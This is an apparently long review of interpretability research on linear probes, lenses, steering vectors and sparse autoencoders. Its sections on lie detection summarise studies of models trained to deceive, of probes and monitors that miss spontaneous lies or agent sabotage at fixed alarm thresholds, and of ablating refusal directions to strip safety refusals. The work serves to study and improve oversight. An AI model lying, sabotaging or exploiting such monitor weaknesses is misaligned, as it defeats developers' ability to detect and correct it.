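*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between reading a concept from a model's activations and steering with it. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the curve. As the researchers varied the curve's average from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a bent path. Linear probes could tell nine averages apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last, but a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 did worse the further along the path it was applied. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the predictions at 500 much too spread out. Steering along the bent path kept the spread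 much closer to the correct value.

### Could the circle be made of separate features?

One reply from defenders of linear features is that a circle can appear even when every month is a separate feature, because some months often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, using only 1,000 numbers. Each word had its own direction by design. The twelve month directions still formed a circle when the researchers plotted them along their two main axes of variation. The same circle appeared in the word data before any network had processed it.

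Arranging features in a circle saves space. Overlap between features can help the network if two words often occur together, because a passage that mentions December probably mentions Christmas too. This differs from the usual picture of superposition, in which overlap is noise that the network must remove. Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of correlation with twelve artificial features, each correlated with its neighbours in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

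This explains how a circle can arise in a network that does no arithmetic with dates, but it doesn't show that the circles in language models arise that way. Prieto and colleagues propose a separate category, "value-coding" features, for ordered shapes that appear without such correlations.

Relying on familiar combinations has a cost when an unusual one comes up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July". Vompa also calculates how much room a linear reading needs when it gets no help from correlations. Suppose there are m features with random directions, k of them are active at once at strengths of up to 1, and there is no other noise. Every reading is within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of dimensions d satisfies

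d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

With 100,000 features, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,350 dimensions are enough when 10 features are active, and about 6,700 are enough when 50 are active. Fewer might be enough in practice, and a trained model's features are not random. Still, the formula suggests that a linear reading could work on simple text and fail on text that involves many concepts at once.

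The other reply is that activations are sums of "atomic" features, and that some of these sums form curved shapes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if such a description exists and its features occur in enough combinations, no equally economical alternative exists. The theory predicts that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features from autoencoders with around 4,000 features also appeared in all five larger sizes. This is good evidence for stable features in general, although other results on sparse autoencoders are less encouraging.

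Giving each day its own atom, pointing to its place on the circle, reproduces the circle perfectly. The same method works for any finite set of points, so the fit is not evidence for the atomic account. Peng and colleagues' theory is stricter because it doesn't allow small groups of atoms to cancel out. Any three directions in a plane can cancel with suitable weights, so seven day atoms confined to one plane would break this rule once a text can have two or more active features. The atomic account of the circle therefore needs each day to have a component of its own outside the plane.

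That gives researchers something to look for. The two accounts also make different predictions in several experiments:

| Experiment | If the months are separate features | If the model stores one position on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Find an activation that must hold both March and September | Probes can recover both months, using components outside the plane | The months are opposite each other, so they cancel |
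| Train a similar model with many more dimensions | The circle fades | The circle remains |
| Train on text in which unrelated months occur together | The order round the circle follows the text | The order follows the calendar, if the model still has to do date arithmetic |
| Rotate the activation within the plane and change nothing else | Answers about dates change little or erratically | Answers move by the matching number of months |

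Rotating the activation is the most practical of these tests because it needs only the finished model. A clear result would show how the model uses the circle, but not where the circle came from. Correlations in the training text might have produced the circle before the model learned to do arithmetic with it, and then both accounts would be partly right. Someone who wants to steer the model has more need to know how it uses the circle than how the circle formed.

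### The Jacobian lens

A tool from 2026 pushes the linear assumption much further than a single probe does. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary one direction at each layer and uses those directions for all prompts and positions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to show which words a model is disposed to say, either now or later. Like Merullo and colleagues, they average Jacobians, but over a thousand varied prompts instead of eight examples of one relation:

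J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ instead of running the remaining layers, then applies the model's usual last step to produce a ranked list of tokens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. But readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and readings from the last few layers showed the next token instead. Barez and colleagues put the useful range for this model at about 38% to 92% of the way through its layers. The basic lens also has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

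Averaging can also hide a concept's effect. If a concept makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half, its average effect is zero. The lens then shows nothing, even though the concept has an effect in every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian as the best linear approximation close to a given activation, and analyses the bias from using it more widely.

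*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents good evidence that the noise in early layers arises because the J-lens reads them badly, not because they contain no such concepts. Like the J-lens, the R-lens uses one matrix per layer, but it simplifies the derivatives so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the final layer. Given a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. At the name "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

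To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers also removed them while the models answered 30 questions that need an intermediate step. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens directions. The R-lens was no better than the J-lens at reading the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. A blank or garbled J-lens reading from an early layer is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

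Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions also contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but they describe the work as preliminary.

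A small experiment on GPT-2 fits this account. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the older logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to an earlier activation. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is weak evidence against the J-lens in general, since the author fitted it on at most 150 sequences and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But skipping the first 32 positions in each sequence, rather than none, improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408.

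The R-lens and the J++ lens improve the matrix, but each still uses only one per layer. If a concept's effect on a word reverses with the context, no single matrix can capture it, however well researchers estimate the average.

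## Do probes and steering vectors keep working on new inputs?

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. A probe can score well on such a test by detecting a correlate of the concept, as it can on the benchmark of harmful commands and harmless questions. If the correlation reverses on new inputs, the probe can do worse than guessing.

### A correlate that reverses

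Suppose each statement is either true or false (t = 1 or −1) and is either what the user asked for or not (c = 1 or −1). The activation has two coordinates, which hold these properties plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1:

x₁ = t + n₁, x₂ = 2c + n₂.

In the training data users always want the truth, so c = t. The best linear probe gives more weight to the coordinate that separates the classes better, and its reading is

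x₁ + 2x₂ = t + 4c + (n₁ + 2n₂).

The noise in this reading has a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24. The average reading is 5 for true statements and −5 for false ones, so a probe with its threshold at zero is right 98.7% of the time. Suppose users start asking for lies, so that c = −t. The average reading for a true statement becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and accuracy drops to 9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

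The truth coordinate has not changed, so a probe that used only x₁ would be right 84% of the time in both settings. It would be the better choice once more than about 16% of statements were reversed, although the other probe would still score higher on the ordinary test. A developer could find the x₁ probe by training on equal amounts of data from both settings, because x₂ would then be unrelated to t and the best linear probe would give it no weight.

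Most studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. In this example the AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.03.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports much the same reversal in real models. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

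The task requires the true bit with allies and the opposite bit with rivals. So with allies, a probe for the truth is also a probe for the required answer, while with rivals, the probe that scores 0.006 for truth scores 0.994 for the required answer. A truth probe that does worse than chance is therefore poor evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

Passing the usual test also did not show which concept a probe had learned. Jayabahu fitted two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one under a reference system prompt and one under a different prompt. Under the second prompt, both probes scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but they scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same rival conversations.

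Fitting the probe on both roles requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The probe fitted this way also had about twice as many training examples, and it may only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu's results support the claim that a linear probe can read a stated bit at the final layer of this Gemma model, at the last token of the prompt, for rivals in this game. They don't cover lies longer than one token.

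### From one kind of lie to another

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well probes transfer between kinds of falsehood in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five sets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also built two sets of lies:

- For sycophantic lies, the model first answered a science question alone. It then saw the question again with a biography of an expert user who preferred another answer, and the researchers kept cases where it switched.
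- For "expectation-inverted" statements, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction.

At layer 33, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five statement types worked well on one another's data, but they scored about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

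A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so a general direction existed. Probes trained on narrower datasets had not found it. This supports training on varied data, but the combined probe could still fail on a new kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the geometry of the probes. If a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new data, they calculate

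cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The correlation between the old and new probes' readings on the new data explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It is less useful for warning that a probe will fail, because the new probe has to be trained on labelled examples of the new kind, and anyone who has those can test the old probe directly.

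*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in the same model on lies the model had produced itself. Most of these lies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of model-written lies and honest answers. Probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers between datasets were worse than chance.

The lies in the hardest dataset are replies in which the model falsely claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects these lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, where every reply in both groups was "I do not know the answer."

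The researchers then built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. The same method worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, the direction might partly reflect the topic.

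Pooled scores can hide failures on rare cases. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Only 4% of the deceptive responses in the test were lies the model told without being instructed to, which are the kind a safety monitor most needs to catch. On these, two versions of the detector scored 0.72 and 0.53.

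One answer is to use a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results, so developers could expect it only if they knew in advance which kind of deception to look for.

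AUROC is also a poor guide to how well a probe will work as an alarm, which needs a fixed threshold and few false positives. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the falsified runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it allowed 1%. In the denial dataset, one of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 and caught none of the 139 lies. It scored most lies higher than honest answers from the same dataset, but all the lies scored below a threshold set on ordinary conversations.

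Probes can still be better than the alternatives. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probes flagged more steps of agents' sabotage than a language model monitoring the agents did, at a 1% false alarm rate. The gap was 25 to 28 percentage points on the largest Qwen model tested. But *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on models trained to lie, after checking that the models held the beliefs they denied. According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary, detectors that read activations did much worse on these models, while a monitor that read the written reasoning still did well.

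The evidence supports the claim that the probes Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary statements rank true and false statements well in Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 33, with activations averaged over the response, for the five types of statement tested. This claim should exclude sycophantic and instructed falsehoods. Before using such a probe as an alarm, a developer would also need to state the share of each kind of lie it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

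### Probes in persona coordinates

A probe with thousands of inputs has many ways to fit quirks of its dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026), Mahadik and Skapars tried probes with only three inputs. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each role's activations at layer 14 and found the three main directions along which the roles differed. The probe's inputs were each activation's positions along these directions. They did the same for sycophancy, with five flattering or agreeable roles and five critical ones.

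Probes on persona coordinates usually transferred better than probes on the full activations across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and persona coordinates helped most with transfers between clusters.

"Sycophancy" may therefore cover two behaviours that the model represents differently. Mahadik and Skapars do not settle whether the clusters are real or come from how they built the persona directions. The clusters also appeared with ordinary probes, which is evidence against the second explanation, but they could still reflect the datasets. Three of the five sycophancy datasets came from one benchmark, and each test set had only 22 to 40 examples.

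The advantage did not carry over to Llama-3.3-70B, where Al Zami and colleagues found that probes in persona coordinates averaged 0.639 on new deception datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. A simpler method using the same roles worked better. Subtracting the average honest role from the average deceptive one gave a single direction that scored 0.832, and adding ten new roles raised this to 0.916. With the added roles, the direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453 to their 0.559.

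Even the successful direction seemed to track wording when the lies were about knowledge. The original deceptive roles mislead by controlling what they disclose, and none of them feigns ignorance. On the dataset of false denials, the direction built from these roles usually ranked honest answers above lies at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.148. Adding roles that feign ignorance raised the score. But when lies and honest denials used the same sentence, the improved direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions.

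The evidence supports using the improved direction at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B to rank lies on datasets like those in Liars' Bench, but not to tell false denials of knowledge from honest ones. Anyone making a claim about a sycophancy probe should name the cluster of datasets researchers tested it on, and treat the other cluster as new inputs.

### How a conversation can reverse a direction

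The inputs to a probe can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and fitted a direction to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They then added up, over a set of questions, how much further along the direction the correct answer was:

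margin = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)],

where φ is the probe's reading. A negative margin means that the direction has reversed.

The researchers first told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin on new science questions turned negative within three exchanges, and a direction for ethics also reversed. These directions might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers tried the same remedy that worked in Jayabahu's game and fitted a new factuality direction on both normal and opposite-day conversations.

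It did not hold up in longer conversations. In one, an AI discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared itself a god. General science questions kept a positive margin throughout, but questions about each conversation's own topic ended up with a negative one. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct answers with no earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
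|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | Not reported | 0% |

A test on general facts would have missed the problem. The reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality, whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had pasted in one from elsewhere. When a script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion-parameter model.

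Lampinen and colleagues think the model was probably playing a role, not changing its beliefs. If so, the direction tracks what is true according to the current character, and the opposite-day examples were not varied enough to separate this from what is actually true. Questions about consciousness are a weak test because their "correct" answers are disputable, but the less ambiguous questions about chakras gave the same result. Whether the model is playing a role or changing its beliefs matters little for lie detection, because the probe would label a false answer factual in both cases.

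The previous study used only a handful of conversations, so a much broader test would help. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found more stability in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 30 personas and followed it for 15 turns. The share of the activations that lay in a fixed ten-dimensional persona subspace changed by at most 0.7 percentage points between turns. However, in two of the models, how well this subspace separated the personas changed by more than the limit the researchers had set in advance. The personas also stayed the same throughout, so the study did not test what happens when a conversation pulls the model into a new role.

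The Gemma results support using the probe on general factual questions, with activations read at the answer token in the later layers, and either no earlier conversation or one like the two long ones tested. They don't support using it on the topic of a conversation in which the model may have taken on a role.

### Steering that works on average

In symbols, steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

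h′ = h + λs,

where s is the steering vector and λ is its strength.

One common way to find s uses pairs of inputs that differ only in the answer, which shows the behaviour in one input but not the other. The researcher subtracts one activation from the other in each pair and averages the differences.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about traits and attitudes. Many vectors worked on average but had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of questions. For example, a vector that strengthens a behaviour by 2 units on 70% of inputs and weakens it by 1 unit on the other 30% would still have an average effect of 1.1 units. Adding instructions to the prompts also weakened the vectors' effects. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models.

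In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), Braun used 36 of these datasets to look for the reason. Braun measured the gap between the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that does not. An input is "anti-steerable" if steering reduces this gap.

Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. The first is the cosine similarity between each activation difference and the average difference. When this similarity was higher, steering had larger effects and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. For example, the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) average to (2, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.97 with that average. The differences (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) average to (0.5, 0), and the similarity is 0.24. The second measurement is the distance between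 the two sets of activations along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each set.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. The vectors from seven prompt styles pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well and did poorly on the same datasets. Braun concludes that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. The two measurements take little compute and can be made before steering a model, but Braun validated them only on new questions from the same datasets, in one fairly old model.

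A successful probe does not guarantee a successful steering vector, which is consistent with the levels of evidence Joshi and colleagues describe. In one of Jayabahu's tests, the more accurate truth probe had less effect on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a general truth direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while most directions for particular kinds of truth made it slightly better. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction just before the model's answer, and steering along it normally pushed the model towards "yes". It pushed the model towards "no" after the chakras conversation but worked as usual after the consciousness conversation.

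The evidence can support a claim that Braun's steering vectors work on new inputs if the claim is limited to Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, with a strength of 1, and to further questions from the dataset that produced each vector. The claim should specify a minimum average effect and, for each behaviour, a maximum share of anti-steerable inputs, where the vector shifts the model away from the intended behaviour. It would not cover free-form replies or prompts with added instructions.

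### Strength and layer

A steering vector does nothing if it is too weak and makes the text incoherent if it is too strong, and the useful range depends on the layer. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested three strengths at each of 31 layers, using a vector meant to make a model write more like a human user. The effect peaked at layers 11 to 13, where the highest strength worked best. From layer 16 onwards the highest strength was often no better than the lowest, and from layer 19 it was sometimes worse.

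Choosing the layer before the steering strength can miss the best combination. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) searches for both together, looking for the layer and range of strengths that give the most control while limiting repetitive or unusable text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) looks for the setting that expresses a trait most strongly while keeping the coherence score at 75 or above. Its initial search uses only five questions per setting, so the chosen strength may not suit other prompts.

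Steering strengths also need a stated scale. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used vectors of length 1 with strengths of 100 in Gemma-2-9B, 15 in Qwen-7B and 2.5 in Llama-3-8B.

The evidence supports steering with the human-user vector at strengths of 0.1 to 0.3 in layers 11 to 13 of the model tested. A claim about the vector needs to give the layers as well as the strengths, because at some other layers more steering within this range made the result worse.

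### One refusal direction or several?

Joad and colleagues asked whether the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported also controls refusals with different causes. They collected 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions with missing information, and requests that assume the model has a body. For each set they calculated a direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

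In Gemma, the directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had a similar effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the responses. Directions from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while others produced safety warnings or brief expressions of confusion.

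The reported strengths were high enough that the models usually refused at least 85% of the harmless prompts, so refusal rates had little room to differ. But Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off at lower strengths, so this limited range is less likely to explain the whole result. At the higher strengths, none of these vectors would come close to meeting a 2% limit on refusals of harmless requests.

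Removing directions gave less consistent results. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts they had refused for other reasons. Yet in a test on prompts from all 11 sets, removing the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. These results are hard to reconcile, because many of the prompts in the combined test concerned safety. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

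*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by searching for directions that control refusal. It finds sets of up to five perpendicular directions b₁ to b₅ such that any combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ₅b₅, with no negative λ and at least one positive,

should also control refusal. The researchers tested this on 256 random combinations from each set. These combinations form a cone, so there can be infinitely many "refusal directions".

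Both descriptions can be useful, but the evidence supports them under different conditions. Joad and colleagues tested adding a vector at one chosen layer in each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This raised refusals in general, including refusals of harmless requests. They tested removal by taking out the mixed direction at every layer, on prompts from the 11 sets, and 13% to 30% of refusals remained.

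## What do sparse features capture, and what do they miss?

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept a researcher has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. An SAE can therefore find concepts nobody thought to look for, but its training doesn't ensure that the features' labels are accurate.

### What the training rewards

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths f, one for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation ĥ:

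f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active at some positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that favours using few features. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once.

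Neither term measures meaning or what the language model does with the activation next. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features, that the model uses them, or that a feature is active whenever its concept is present. Features that look sensible are not strong evidence either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among the methods that can give plausible explanations of untrained, random networks.

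### The part that the features leave out

SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly. To see how much the error matters, researchers can replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that with the best SAEs of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Replacing several layers at once, as a study of circuits might require, could make the predictions even worse.

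Bushnaq thinks the usual way of reporting the damage obscures how large it is. An increase in the model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on a linear scale as one from 4.5 to 5.0, but the first undoes far more training compute, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. The conversion from loss to compute is rough, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for it is hard to find.

Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better, but according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, better reconstruction may be a poor guide to how well they do on practical tasks. A large reconstruction error can at least be a sign that an input is unusual.

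### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, as when "maths" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, where the correct label is never in doubt. They mostly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, they found one feature for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

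To count splits, they measured how well the best single feature identified a letter, then the best two together, and so on. Their measure, F1, combines precision P (the share of a feature's activations that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases that it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An extra feature counted as a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. In clear cases such as the letter L, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

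Splitting does little harm if someone finds all the pieces. It may also reverse. Peng and colleagues studied three hierarchies of concepts (prefixes, geography and species) in SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In some cases, a broad feature faded as the dictionary grew and then returned in a larger one. The two largest SAEs, with about 65,000 and 131,000 features, were best at recovering every level of the hierarchies.

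### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature stays in the dictionary and still looks right. A small example shows why the training favours it. Let s and w be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose that the activation is s for an ordinary word beginning with S, and s + w for the word "short". Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
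|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" feature | s | s |
| Direction of the "short" feature | w | (s + w)/√2 |
| Strengths on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, so training selects for it. Its "short" feature has absorbed the S direction, and its "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short", even though the word starts with S. Limiting the number of active features has the same effect, because the second dictionary uses only one feature for "short".

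Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE with four features on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only alongside a more common one, the rarer concept's feature absorbed the common one's direction.

The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 3, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as feature 6510's is when that feature is active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

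To check that the model was using this, the researchers ablated the features one at a time and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. The measure also relies on ablation, which doesn't work beyond layer 17 because the model has by then moved the information about the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this limit by measuring how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction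 instead of ablating features.

Much of the evidence still concerns spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same letter task, although *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement to families of concepts. The mechanism should apply to any concept that has more specific cases, such as deception, but it could occur more or less often there than in spelling.

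Peng and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their largest SAEs recovered broad and narrow features together. But they counted a concept as recovered if a feature matched it above a threshold, and a feature can do that while missing some specific cases. They also studied models that turn text into vectors, while Chanin and colleagues studied models that generate text.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

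Peng and colleagues note that SAEs can learn different features even when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Their own experiments varied the training data, which is a larger change. Between pairs of SAEs trained on five different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main axes of variation, the share that matched was usually 0% and never above 15%.

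This is good evidence that SAEs find something that doesn't depend on one dataset, but 41% to 74% of the features in one dictionary had no match in another. Peng and colleagues think this is because an SAE of limited size recovers the concepts most common in its own training text. If so, a developer who wants a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour should include examples of it in the SAE's training data, and a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

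Any claim about when a feature is valid has to specify the exact SAE as well as the model. A feature that appears with several training seeds is less likely to be an accident of one run.

### Labels written from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active. Those passages reveal little about what its weak activations mean and nothing about the cases where it should activate but doesn't. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that weak activations often don't seem interpretable, and that features that do seem interpretable have many false negatives.

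The S feature has an F1 of 0.81. If it never activated on a wrong word, its recall would be 0.81/(2 − 0.81) = 0.68, so it would miss 32% of the words that start with S. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 19% of those words, and 19% of its activations would be wrong. In either case, the examples that activate it most strongly could all be correct.

The balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on how the SAE was tuned. In Gemma Scope, SAEs with few active features tended to give few false alarms but miss many cases, while those with many active features did the reverse, and none of them matched the linear probes.

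### Do features make better probes?

Like persona coordinates, SAE features let a probe use only a few inputs, which might help it hold up better when the data changes. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including some with jailbreaks, and then evaluated them on new kinds of jailbreak. The SAE probes did worse than linear probes on the full activations, which were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

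Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, similarly found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under difficult conditions. Simpler methods also achieved similar results in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where SAEs had at first seemed useful.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in an article on detecting personal data that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they have mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. The criticism is reasonable for many benchmarks but less convincing for the harmful-intent test, where the jailbreaks were new.

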